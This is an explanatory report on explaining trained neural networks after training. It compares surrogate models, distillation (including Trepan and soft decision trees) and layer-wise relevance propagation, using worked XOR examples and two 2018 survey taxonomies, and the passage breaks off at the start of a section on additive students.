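# Model distillation, layer-wise relevance propagation and surrogate models as explanations of neural networks

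## What does it mean to explain a trained neural network?

Model distillation, surrogate models and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are techniques for explaining a neural network after training. A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph into a score for "dog". A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the rule connecting inputs to outputs by adjusting the program's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples. Even if the trained network works very well, its makers may be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. In distillation and surrogate modeling, people fit a simpler model to the network's outputs and examine that model instead. LRP divides one output score among the inputs by working backwards through the network's internal numbers.

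Good test results do not remove the need for an explanation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that produced the pattern. Checking the predictions against past records would not have exposed the problem. To find it, somebody had to see which facts about the patient raised or lowered the predicted risk.

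The *target network* is the trained network that someone wants to explain. A *post hoc explanation* is an account of it produced after training, without changing the network.

### From inputs to an output score

Neural networks consist of units. As Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, set it out, a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more number called the bias:

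z = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn

The unit then passes z through a fixed function, and the result is the unit's activation. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, a ReLU unit with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 has z = 0 on the inputs (0, 1), so its activation is 0. On the inputs (1, 1), z is 1 and the activation is also 1.

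The units are arranged in layers. Each hidden layer takes the inputs or the previous layer's activations, and the output layer turns the last hidden layer's activations into one or more scores. A classifier has one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, the largest of six scores is 3.2, which softmax converts to a probability of 0.74.

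Training sets a network's weights and biases. The training examples specify what the output layer should produce but not what the hidden layers should produce, which is why those layers are called "hidden", according to *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. So nobody assigned the hidden units a meaning that an investigator could look up afterwards.

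### Two networks small enough to check by hand

The exclusive-or function, XOR, takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A single unit cannot compute it. When x1 is 0 the output has to rise as x2 goes from 0 to 1, and when x1 is 1 the output has to fall. One fixed weight on x2 cannot do both. A hidden layer of two units is enough, though, and there is more than one way to build it:

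Network A: y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

Network B: y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

*Deep Feedforward Networks* uses Network B as its worked example and notes that training could equally well find other solutions, and would rarely produce such clean whole numbers. Jurafsky and Martin print the same weights with another ReLU on the output, which makes no difference on the four binary inputs but would turn any negative output into 0. Network B as defined here has no output ReLU.

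| Input (x1, x2) | A: hidden activations | A: output | B: hidden activations | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0 | 2, 1 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 3, 2 | −1 |

A and B give the same outputs on all four binary inputs, but their hidden activations show that they calculate them differently. A uses the difference between the inputs, and B uses their sum. At (1, 1), both hidden units of A are at 0, while both hidden units of B are active and their contributions to the output (2 and −2) cancel. B also produces identical hidden activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so its output layer cannot distinguish these inputs. A produces different hidden activations for those two inputs but identical ones for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

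If the four binary inputs are the training data, (2, 1) is an *off-distribution input*, meaning one unlike those the network was trained on. A returns 1 there and B returns −1, and neither is wrong because XOR is not defined at (2, 1). The networks also disagree within the range of the training data. At (0.5, 0.5), the center of the four inputs, A returns 0 and B returns 1.

### Why the weights are not an explanation

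Each of these networks has only six weights and three biases, but the effect of a weight still depends on the input and the resulting state of the unit it multiplies. The −2 in network B contributes nothing on three of the four binary inputs, because the unit it multiplies is at 0. On the remaining input, it cancels the rest of the sum.

*Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online book on interpretable machine learning, notes that one prediction by a neural network can take millions of multiplications, with the weights interacting in ways that no human can follow. Anyone who has the weights can recompute every output exactly, but they still lack a description of the computation that is short enough to use.

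Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every step of the calculation in reasonable time. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) lists the models that researchers usually accept as readable: decision trees (branching sequences of tests that end in an answer), if-then rules, and linear models, which multiply each input by one weight and add up the results. Getting a model that is readable by design requires restricting training to such forms. A post hoc explanation leaves the choice of model open and tries to explain how the model works after it has been trained.

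However, form alone doesn't make a model readable. Lipton notes that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. For this reason, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, caps the depth of its standard decision trees. Networks A and B are readable by the same standard, and this report uses them because anyone can compare an explanation of them with their arithmetic.

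Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which many language models weight some words more heavily than others. Researchers had read those weights as a built-in explanation until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on the practice.

### What an explanation covers and what it needs

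A *global* explanation concerns the model's behaviour in general, and a *local* explanation concerns one prediction. A small decision tree offers both. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) observes that the whole tree is a global explanation of every prediction the model makes. The path of tests that one loan applicant's data took through the tree is a local explanation of that applicant's result. The term "global" is used loosely. Guidotti and colleagues use it to mean that a person can follow the model's whole logic to every possible outcome, whereas *Methods Overview* applies it to methods that only describe average behaviour over a dataset.

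Techniques also differ in the access they require. A *model-agnostic* technique needs only inputs and outputs, so an investigator can apply it to a network on someone else's server or reuse it on a different network. A *model-specific* technique needs the weights or the activations.

The two example networks show why that choice matters. If an investigator can only submit inputs and record outputs, and submits only the four binary inputs, the records for A and B are identical. No model-agnostic technique can then extract from those records an explanation that fits A but not B. To tell the networks apart, the investigator must either examine their internals or submit other inputs, such as (2, 1), for which the training data did not determine the correct output.

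### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

A *surrogate model* is a simpler model fitted to the target network's outputs and interpreted in place of the network. One might want three different things from it.

*Accuracy* is agreement with the right answers, while *fidelity* is agreement with the target network's outputs on a stated set of inputs, whether or not those outputs are right. Suppose a network misclassifies 10 of 100 loan applications. A surrogate with 100% fidelity on those applications repeats all ten mistakes, so its accuracy is 90%. A surrogate meant to explain the network should repeat them, because one that corrected them would describe a different model.

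An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the target network uses and computes. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They also point out that inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

Networks A and B are a counterexample to that assumption on the binary inputs. Suppose A is the surrogate and B is the target. A is short and readable, and its fidelity is perfect because it agrees with B on all four training inputs. But a person who reads A will wrongly conclude that B measures how far apart the two inputs are. B actually adds the inputs and subtracts a penalty once the total exceeds 1.

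Four inputs are too few to test the surrogate, and a test at (2, 1) would have exposed its error. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless the set of inputs is reported with it. But even testing every input would not show whether a surrogate computes its outputs the same way as the network. The formula 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − (x1 − x2), for example, returns exactly what network A returns for every pair of numbers, but by different steps. This difference matters to a reader who plans to modify a hidden unit, but not to one who only needs to predict outputs.

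Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from criminal justice. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again depend on age and criminal history and do not explicitly use race. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, a surrogate built on race could mimic such a model fairly well, and its readers would conclude that the model uses race. Rudin thinks something like this happened to COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model with race among its inputs to the COMPAS scores, and took the result as evidence that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects to that inference about how COMPAS works. Her objection does not affect ProPublica's separate finding, reported by Guidotti and colleagues, that among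 people who did not reoffend, the score rated black defendants as high risk twice as often as white defendants. That finding concerns outcomes, which can be measured without knowing how the score works.

Many different mechanisms can fit the same behaviour, even in a small network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. They tested every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then counted the ways to interpret each sub-network's units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, consistent with the units' activations, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per sub-network. When they repeated this for networks with hidden layers of two to five units, the median number of interpretations per network rose with layer size from 38 to 910,000,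 and no network had exactly one.

These are toy networks, and the problem might conceivably fade in large ones. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects this should show why, and they found 3,209 valid sub-networks in just the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. The result is discouraging for surrogates, because the interpretations in this experiment had to fit the activations as well as the outputs, whereas a surrogate's fidelity depends only on the outputs.

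Faithfulness is also hard to measure. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes tests of faithfulness as proxies that rest on different assumptions, so their results can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued for assessing how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs, instead of expecting a yes or no, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will deviate from it somewhere.

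### How the three techniques relate

*Distillation* means training a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher, across a set of inputs. If the student is a readable model, such as a small decision tree, it is a global surrogate for the teacher. A *local surrogate* applies the same idea to a smaller set of inputs. Methods such as LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fit a simple model only to inputs near the one being explained, so it may not match the network elsewhere. Both kinds of surrogate are usually model-agnostic, and both are open to the failure in which A stands in for B. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is local and model-specific, and uses no second model. It produces an *attribution*, which gives each input feature a score for its share in one output. Because LRP uses the network's weights and activations, it can in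 principle treat A and B differently even where their outputs coincide. Its weakness is that the network's arithmetic does not determine how to divide an output into shares, so whoever applies LRP has to choose a rule.

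## How do the two surveys classify these techniques?

Two 2018 surveys, one by Guidotti and colleagues in August and Adadi and Berrada's *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* in September, review methods for explaining machine learning models. Both cover tree surrogates, LIME and LRP, but they classify them by different principles, and some of their labels are misleading. The labels could lead a reader to think that LRP works without access to a network's weights, or that fitting a decision tree to a network is three different techniques.

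### Adadi and Berrada: sorting by technique

Adadi and Berrada searched Scopus, IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, Google Scholar, CiteSeer and ScienceDirect for papers from 2004 to 2018, and added preprints. They combined words such as "interpretable", "intelligible" and "black box" with words such as "machine learning" and "classifier". They checked titles, abstracts and keywords, then followed the references and citations of the selected papers. This gave them 381 papers. Their search words did not include "distillation" or "surrogate", so a paper only about compressing a model could have entered the collection only through a citation.

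They give four reasons for wanting an explanation, and accept that the reasons overlap. The first is to justify a decision, for example to a customer who has a legal right to know the grounds for it. The second is to control a system by finding its flaws before it does damage. The third is to improve the system, since a developer who knows why a model produced an output has some idea of what to change. The fourth is to discover something. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go much better than people do, and whose strategy people would like to learn. These purposes call for different techniques. A local surrogate or LRP could be enough to justify one decision, because it explains that decision, whereas learning a whole strategy requires a global explanation.

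Adadi and Berrada also report an objection from Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, who pointed out that humans are not very good at explaining their own decisions either and argued that people could judge an AI system by watching its outputs over time. Adadi and Berrada grant that explanations take considerable resources and are not always necessary. They think the need depends on how opaque the algorithm is and how serious an error would be, so a system that chooses advertisements needs less explaining than one that diagnoses patients. The pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk is a good counterexample to Norvig's argument, because watching its outputs would have exposed the problem only after doctors had begun to act on them.

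Adadi and Berrada's survey divides methods in three ways: readable by design or explained post hoc, global or local, and model-specific or model-agnostic. Most of the papers in their collection covered model-agnostic methods, which they split into four groups.

*Visualization* contains surrogate models and two kinds of plot. The surrogates include LIME, which is a surrogate for a single prediction, and decision trees trained to imitate a whole model. A partial dependence plot shows how the average output changes as one input varies. An individual conditional expectation plot draws a separate line for each example, which can show effects that averaging hides, as with XOR. On the four binary input pairs, networks A and B both return one 0 and one 1 for each value of x1. The average is always 0.5, so the partial dependence plot for x1 is flat and x1 appears to have no effect. The individual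 lines show that the output rises with x1 when x2 is 0 and falls with x1 when x2 is 1.

*Knowledge extraction* contains rule extraction and distillation. Pedagogical rule extraction methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs. Decompositional methods derive rules from the individual units inside the network, and eclectic methods combine the two approaches. The survey describes distillation as a form of compression that transfers information from a deep network to a shallow one. Engineers first used it to save time and computing power, and researchers later adopted it for explanation.

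*Influence methods* contains sensitivity analysis, LRP and measures of feature importance. The group is defined as methods in which the investigator changes an input or an internal component and records how much the model's performance changes. *Example-based explanation* contains prototypes (typical examples from the data), criticisms (examples that the prototypes represent badly) and counterfactuals (the smallest changes that would have led to a different decision).

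### Guidotti and colleagues: sorting by problem

Guidotti and colleagues start from what the investigator has and what the investigator wants to obtain. They define four problems, which the table below restates in words and applies to the XOR networks.

| Problem | What the investigator starts with | What the method must return | Example with XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | A black box and a set of inputs | A readable global predictor that imitates the black box, and an explanation drawn from it | A tree that tests x1, then x2 |
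| Outcome explanation | A black box and one input | A readable local predictor, and an explanation of that one output | "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, so the output is 0" |
| Model inspection | A black box and a set of inputs | A picture or text that shows some property of the black box | A plot of the output as x1 goes from 0 to 2 while x2 stays at 1 |
| Transparent box design | Training data with the right answers | A readable predictor, local or global | A tree learned from the XOR table itself |

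Transparent box design involves no black box, so it is not a form of post hoc explanation. For XOR, it gives the same tree as model explanation, because A and B get all four inputs right, leaving no mistakes for a surrogate to copy.

Model inspection requires less than model explanation because it doesn't have to imitate the whole network, but it can still reveal things that an imitation misses. For example, the plot in the table falls steadily from 1 to −1 for network B, while for network A it falls from 1 to 0 and then rises back to 1. A tree fitted to the four binary inputs would be the same for both networks.

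Within each problem, the survey sorts methods by what it calls the explanator, the form in which the explanation arrives. It recognises eight of these:

- decision trees
- decision rules
- feature importance, a weight for each input
- saliency masks, which highlight the decisive parts of an image or text
- sensitivity analysis, which studies how uncertainty in the inputs affects the output
- partial dependence plots
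- prototype selection
- activation maximization, a search for inputs that strongly activate a chosen unit

Saliency masks and feature importance overlap, and Guidotti and colleagues describe them as two ways of building the same explanation.

Guidotti and colleagues call the usual procedure *reverse engineering*. The investigator submits a set of inputs to the black box, records its outputs as if they were the correct labels, and trains a readable predictor on the result. The set may include randomly altered copies of real inputs, so the investigator can collect as many labelled examples as they like. For images and text, Guidotti and colleagues warn that changes too small for a person to notice can flip a deep network's output. Methods for such data should therefore, in theory, avoid completely random alterations, though in practice some use them.

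The survey's tables have a column headed "General", which records whether a method would work on any kind of black box because it doesn't use the model's internals. A separate column names the kind of black box the method's inventors designed it for. Trepan, a 1996 method that grows a decision tree by querying a trained network, is listed as a method for neural networks, but it is also general because it uses the network only to answer queries.

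In their survey, Guidotti and colleagues ask whether the investigator can query the black box at will or has only a fixed set of past decisions, but they leave the question open because the literature offered too little material. Whether a general method can tell network A from network B depends on the answer, because telling them apart requires a query outside the four binary inputs.

### Where the three techniques end up

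| Technique | Adadi and Berrada | Guidotti and colleagues: problem | Explanator | General? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree fitted to a whole network, such as Trepan | Surrogate model, rule extraction or distillation | Model explanation | Decision tree | Yes |
| LIME | Surrogate model, under visualization | Outcome explanation | Feature importance | Yes |
| LRP | Influence method | Outcome explanation | Saliency mask | No |

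The types of data that the methods handle follow the same division. Of the 25 methods that Guidotti and colleagues list under model explanation, 24 are for tabular data and one accepts any type. Of the 22 under outcome explanation, half are for images. Guidotti and colleagues attribute this gap to the fact that trees and rules can't be applied to pixels or raw text until the data are transformed. As of 2018, then, there were plenty of methods for explaining a single prediction of an image classifier, but almost none for explaining the whole network.

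An early draft of the survey had only seven methods under outcome explanation, and LRP was not among them. The published version covers LRP under two names, "PWD" for the pixel-wise decomposition of 2015 and "DTD" for deep Taylor decomposition, a later development. It also includes a 2016 study that applied LRP to a network for classifying EEG recordings of brain activity. The table lists that study's data type as images, although the survey's text describes EEG data as roughly tabular.

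### Is LRP model-agnostic?

LRP isn't model-agnostic, because it needs the network's weights and activations. Yet Adadi and Berrada discuss it in their overview of model-agnostic methods. They introduce the four groups by saying that most of the papers they reviewed were model-agnostic, so one could charitably read the groups as a list with a few exceptions. Decompositional rule extraction is another exception, because it also requires access to the network's internals. But a reader who wants a technique for a model on someone else's server will reasonably consult that list, and LRP can't be used on such a model.

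The misplacement also confuses a comparison that Adadi and Berrada make. They write that model-agnostic techniques are convenient but depend on surrogate models, which makes their explanations less accurate, whereas model-specific techniques interpret the model directly. This warning is fair for LIME but does not apply to partial dependence plots or sensitivity analysis, which query the model without fitting a surrogate. LRP also has no surrogate, but direct access to the weights does not guarantee accuracy, because LRP requires a choice of rule.

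LRP also fits poorly into the influence group, because it runs the network once on the unchanged input and then works backwards, rather than changing an input and observing the effect. Adadi and Berrada themselves draw a related distinction between LRP and sensitivity analysis, observing that sensitivity analysis explains changes in the output but not the output's value. For example, Network A outputs 1 at (1, 0). The output's slope there is 1 with respect to x1 and −1 with respect to x2, so sensitivity analysis ranks the two inputs as equally important. These slopes add up to 0 and do not account for the output of 1, which LRP aims to divide between the inputs.

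Guidotti and colleagues write that the methods producing saliency masks for deep networks are "always not generalizable". This is correct for LRP, which needs access to the network's internals, but it would be too strong as a claim about masks in general. By their own account, LIME works on any type of data and any black box. LIME can also explain an image by marking the regions that mattered, which looks much like a mask.

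Their formal definition causes a different difficulty. It requires an outcome explanation to come from a readable local predictor, meaning a small model that takes an input and returns an answer. LIME builds one, but LRP returns a list of scores, which cannot take a new input and produce a prediction. The survey counts the mask itself as the local predictor, which is a very loose use of the term. Model inspection would suit LRP better because it requires only a representation of some property of the black box. Guidotti and colleagues concede that several of the mask methods could go under either problem, and they enter two of them in both tables. They also put integrated gradients under inspection, although it assigns a network's prediction to its input features as LRP does, so close relatives of LRP appear under both problems.

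### One tree, three labels

Suppose an investigator runs 10,000 inputs through a network, records its outputs and trains a decision tree on them. In Adadi and Berrada's scheme, the tree is a surrogate model, which they classify as visualization, and they give decision trees as a typical form of surrogate. The tree also fits both of their categories of knowledge extraction. It is the product of pedagogical rule extraction, because every path from the top of the tree to a leaf is an if-then rule, and it is a distilled model, with the network as teacher and the tree as student.

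The labels come from different research communities. People who write about rule extraction focus on the form of the result, while those who write about distillation focus on how the student learns. A technique can fit more than one label, so a count of papers under each heading would partly measure which vocabulary researchers preferred. "Visualization" is the least helpful of the three labels, since a linear surrogate can be a list of five numbers with no plot.

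Guidotti and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by asking what the tree is for. Their main text and reference list never use the word "distillation", but they do describe the technique. For example, they discuss a 2013 study that used a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote) to label a very large artificial dataset, trained a single tree on it, and then cut the tree down to a depth that people could follow. In this report's terms, that is distillation into a readable student.

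TreeView, a method for inspecting deep networks, ends by displaying a surrogate decision tree that approximates the black box. Their survey lists it under model inspection, although this last step sounds like model explanation. Adadi and Berrada group it with surrogate models.

### How the surveys treat evaluation

Adadi and Berrada credit the other survey, by Guidotti and colleagues, with a detailed taxonomy. But they say it covers only the mechanisms of interpretability and ignores other aspects, such as evaluation. They also say it has so much technical detail that it is hard to get a quick overview.

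The criticism is partly fair. Guidotti and colleagues define fidelity and discuss how researchers measure complexity, for instance by the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. But their tables record whether each paper provides examples, code and data, not how well the method performed. Someone choosing between Trepan and a rival tree method can learn how each works, but not which one imitates a network more closely. Their definition of fidelity also covers only explanations that make predictions, such as a distilled tree or a LIME model, so it can't be applied to an LRP relevance map.

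Adadi and Berrada devote a separate part of their survey to evaluation, based on a scheme by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. In an application-grounded test, the intended users, typically experts in the field, work with the explanation in the real task. In a human-grounded test, lay people do a simplified version of the task. A functionally grounded test uses a measure that earlier experiments have validated, without involving people. For a decision tree that explains a diagnostic network, the three tests could be a trial with doctors, a quiz for volunteers, and a count of the tree's levels.

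They found few papers that evaluated explanations at all. In one experiment they describe, researchers varied the number of inputs to a model and whether participants could see its workings. People who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at predicting what the model would do, but the researchers found no significant difference in trust or in prediction errors. Guidotti and colleagues similarly conclude that researchers had not agreed on what an explanation is, and that nobody had seriously tried to measure how well people can understand one.

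Neither fidelity nor tests with users can establish whether an explanation is faithful. The example of networks A and B shows this for fidelity. Tests with users measure whether people can work with an explanation, and people might work comfortably with a clear account of the wrong mechanism.

### Later schemes

*Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Das and Rad, 2020) sorts methods by scope (local or global), usage (built into the model or post hoc) and methodology (backpropagation or perturbation). Backpropagation methods send a signal from the output back through the network, while perturbation methods alter the input and observe the result. This distinction fixes the main fault in Adadi and Berrada's grouping. LRP is a backpropagation method, so it needs access to the network's internals, while LIME is a perturbation method and needs only inputs and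 outputs. Distillation is harder to place, because a student can learn from a teacher's answers to unaltered data, with no signal passing back through the teacher.

By 2025, researchers counted more kinds of output as explanations. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey that extends to large language models, defines explainability as the ability of a model "(or its surrogate)" to describe explicitly what informs its decisions, through logical rules, question answering or similar means. None of the eight explanators in the 2018 survey was a written answer to a question. The definition also allows a surrogate to supply the description. This is convenient when the model is too large to read, but it assumes that the surrogate's reasons are also the model's, an assumption that can fail when one model stands in for another.

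## How does distillation turn a network into a readable model?

Much of the method of distillation comes from engineers who wanted smaller models, not readable ones. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) compressed ensembles (sets of models that pool their predictions) into smaller, faster models, usually with little loss in performance. They had in mind devices such as hearing aids, which lack the computing power to run a large ensemble. People who want an explanation can use much the same training procedure, but they need a readable student model.

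### Soft targets and temperature

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained the student on the teacher's whole set of class probabilities, which they call soft targets, rather than only on its top answer for each input. The probabilities of the wrong answers carry information that the top answer alone leaves out. For example, a classifier that recognises a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than that of "carrot".

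Some of these probabilities are too small to affect training. One handwritten 2 might have a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide every score by a number T, the temperature, before they apply softmax:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score for class i and q_i is its probability. Setting T to 1 gives ordinary softmax. With three classes that score 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities (rounded, so the rows add up to 1.01) are:

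| Temperature | Score 4 | Score 2 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| T = 4 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Raising the temperature T from 1 to 4 keeps the classes in the same order but increases the last class's probability from about a fiftieth of the first one's to more than a third of it.

Training then adjusts the student to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = a·T²·CE(p, q) + (1 − a)·CE(y, q′)

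In the soft term, p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T. In the other term, y is the correct label and q′ contains the student's probabilities at T = 1. CE is the cross-entropy, −Σ p_i·log(q_i), which for a given p is smallest when q equals p. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with most of the weight on the soft targets.

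The factor T² compensates for the weaker training signal at high temperatures. The slope of CE(p, q) with respect to the student's i-th score is (q_i − p_i)/T. Suppose the student starts with all three scores at 0, so that each class has a probability of one third. For the top class in the example, the slope is −0.53 at T = 1 but only −0.043 at T = 4. Multiplying the latter by 16 gives −0.69, so the soft term keeps roughly the same influence when the temperature changes. At very high temperatures, minimising the soft term amounts to matching the teacher's scores directly, provided each set of scores averages 0.

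Hinton and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one with 800 units per layer made 146. With soft targets from the large network at T = 20, the smaller network made 74. They also removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they raised the student's bias for that class, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, apparently because the soft targets for other digits contained a good deal of information about what a 3 looks like. They tuned that bias on the test set, which inflates the figure.

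### Why a small student is not yet an explanation

The student that made 74 errors needs less computation than its teacher, but it is no easier to read, with 640,000 weights between its two hidden layers alone. Compression succeeds if the student's outputs are good, even if its inner workings are unreadable. To explain the teacher, researchers have to choose a form of student that people can follow, then test how well a student of that form can match the teacher.

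A distilled tree shows the path of tests that leads to a prediction, and a rule list shows the first rule that applies. An additive model has a curve for each input, and a formula is a single equation. These forms are all more restricted than a network, so they usually lose some fidelity to it.

In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) think it wise to stop trying to understand a deep network through its individual hidden units. They propose training a tree that copies the network's outputs but "works in a completely different way". *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), a guide for newcomers, warns that a distilled model gives no deep insight into the network's internal representations, though it can show which features and rules account for the outputs.

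### Trepan

Readable student models predate the term "distillation". Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced Trepan, the 1996 method that the surveys list under tree surrogates. Trepan uses the network only to label inputs, and it builds the tree as follows.

1. Trepan runs the training inputs through the network and replaces their labels with the network's outputs. All of them start at the root of the tree.
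2. It picks the node where another test could improve fidelity most. The score of a node is reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive there. A node that 40% of inputs reach, with 95% fidelity, scores 0.02. One that only 10% reach, with 70% fidelity, scores 0.03, so Trepan expands it first.
3. It draws extra inputs that satisfy every test on the path to that node, and has the network label them.
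4. It chooses the test that best separates the network's outputs, and creates a new node for each result of the test.
5. It turns a new node into a leaf if, with high confidence, nearly all inputs that reach it get the same output from the network. Otherwise the node waits its turn, until the tree reaches a size limit.

Each test in a tree divides the data, so an ordinary algorithm has only a handful of examples left when it chooses the lowest tests. The extra inputs in step 3 solve this problem. Craven and Shavlik had Trepan use at least 1,000 inputs to choose each test. But Trepan draws each feature's value separately, from that feature's distribution in the training data. It can therefore combine values that never occur together, so some of its queries are off-distribution.

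The tests in step 4 can be *m-of-n* tests, which are true when at least m out of n conditions hold. For example, a test could be true when someone meets at least two of the conditions "over 60", "smoker" and "high cholesterol". A tree that tests one condition at a time needs five nodes to express the same test. Trepan starts from the best single condition and adds others one at a time, each time either keeping m the same or raising it by 1.

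Craven and Shavlik compared Trepan's trees with those of C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns from the data's own labels. They limited each Trepan tree to 15 tests.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Tests in tree: C4.5 / Trepan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
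| Protein coding (DNA) | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. Node counts slightly understate the complexity of Trepan's trees because an m-of-n test contains several conditions. Measured by conditions, Trepan's protein-coding tree is smaller than C4.5's (36 against 155), but its promoter tree is larger (23.8 against 11.2).

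The promoter tree also agreed with the correct labels more often (87.6%) than with the network it was meant to describe (85.7%). Anyone who used it to predict the network's output would be wrong about one time in seven, even though the tree is a decent classifier.

*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents an algorithm that distils networks into trees in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It is faster than any known algorithm for learning trees from data or queries alone, but it also uses the network's internal structure, so unlike Trepan it isn't model-agnostic.

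### Network A as a tree

Network A returns 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). A tree that tests only whether x1 equals 1 puts two inputs in each leaf. The network returns 0 for one of them and 1 for the other, so whichever value the leaf predicts, it matches the network on one of the two inputs. The tree's fidelity is therefore 50%. Testing x2 instead gives the same result.

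With a second level that tests x2, every input has its own leaf and fidelity is 100%. The tree then returns x2 if x1 is 0, and 1 − x2 if x1 is 1. Nothing in the tree corresponds to the subtraction in A's hidden units.

An algorithm could easily miss this tree. Most tree learners score a test by how much it immediately separates the outputs, and here neither x1 nor x2 separates them. A learner that stops when no single test helps would return one leaf. The m-of-n test "at least 2 of: x1 = 1, x2 = 1" does a little better. It isolates (1, 1), and a tree with only that test matches three of the four outputs.

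### Soft decision trees

Frosst and Hinton wanted trees that could learn from soft targets and handle images, where testing one pixel at a time doesn't work. Each inner node of their soft decision tree multiplies the whole input by a set of weights (a filter), adds a bias, and turns the result into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. Each leaf holds a set of class probabilities that is the same for every input. Because the tree's output changes smoothly with its weights, biases and leaf probabilities, gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, can adjust them all at once instead of fixing one test after another. A penalty discourages nodes from sending nearly all inputs down one branch.

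Frosst and Hinton classify an image using the leaf it is most likely to reach. Averaging over all leaves was marginally more accurate, but explaining one prediction would then involve all 255 filters in a tree of depth 8, instead of the 8 on a single path. A person can view each filter as a picture. In a smaller tree, for example, the filter that separates 3 from 8 picks out the two areas where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8.

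On MNIST, the teacher network reached 99.21% accuracy. A depth-8 soft tree trained on the correct labels reached at most 94.45%, while one trained on a mixture of the labels and the teacher's predictions reached 96.76%, closing about half the gap. On Connect 4 positions, distillation raised the tree's accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60%. The first filter of that tree separated games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre, the kind of pattern someone might hope to learn from a distilled model.

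Frosst and Hinton report accuracy but not fidelity, though the accuracies of the teacher and the distilled tree limit what the fidelity can be. On MNIST the teacher errs on 0.79% of images and the tree on 3.24%, so the two must disagree on at least 2.45% of images and at most 4.03%. Fidelity therefore lies between about 96% and 97.5%. On their dataset of printed capital letters, the teacher scored 95.9% and the tree 81.0%, so fidelity cannot exceed about 85%.

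### Additive students

In an additive student, each feature makes its own contribution to the output, and the student adds them up:

F̂(x) = h0 + h1(x1) + h2(x2) + … + hn(xn)

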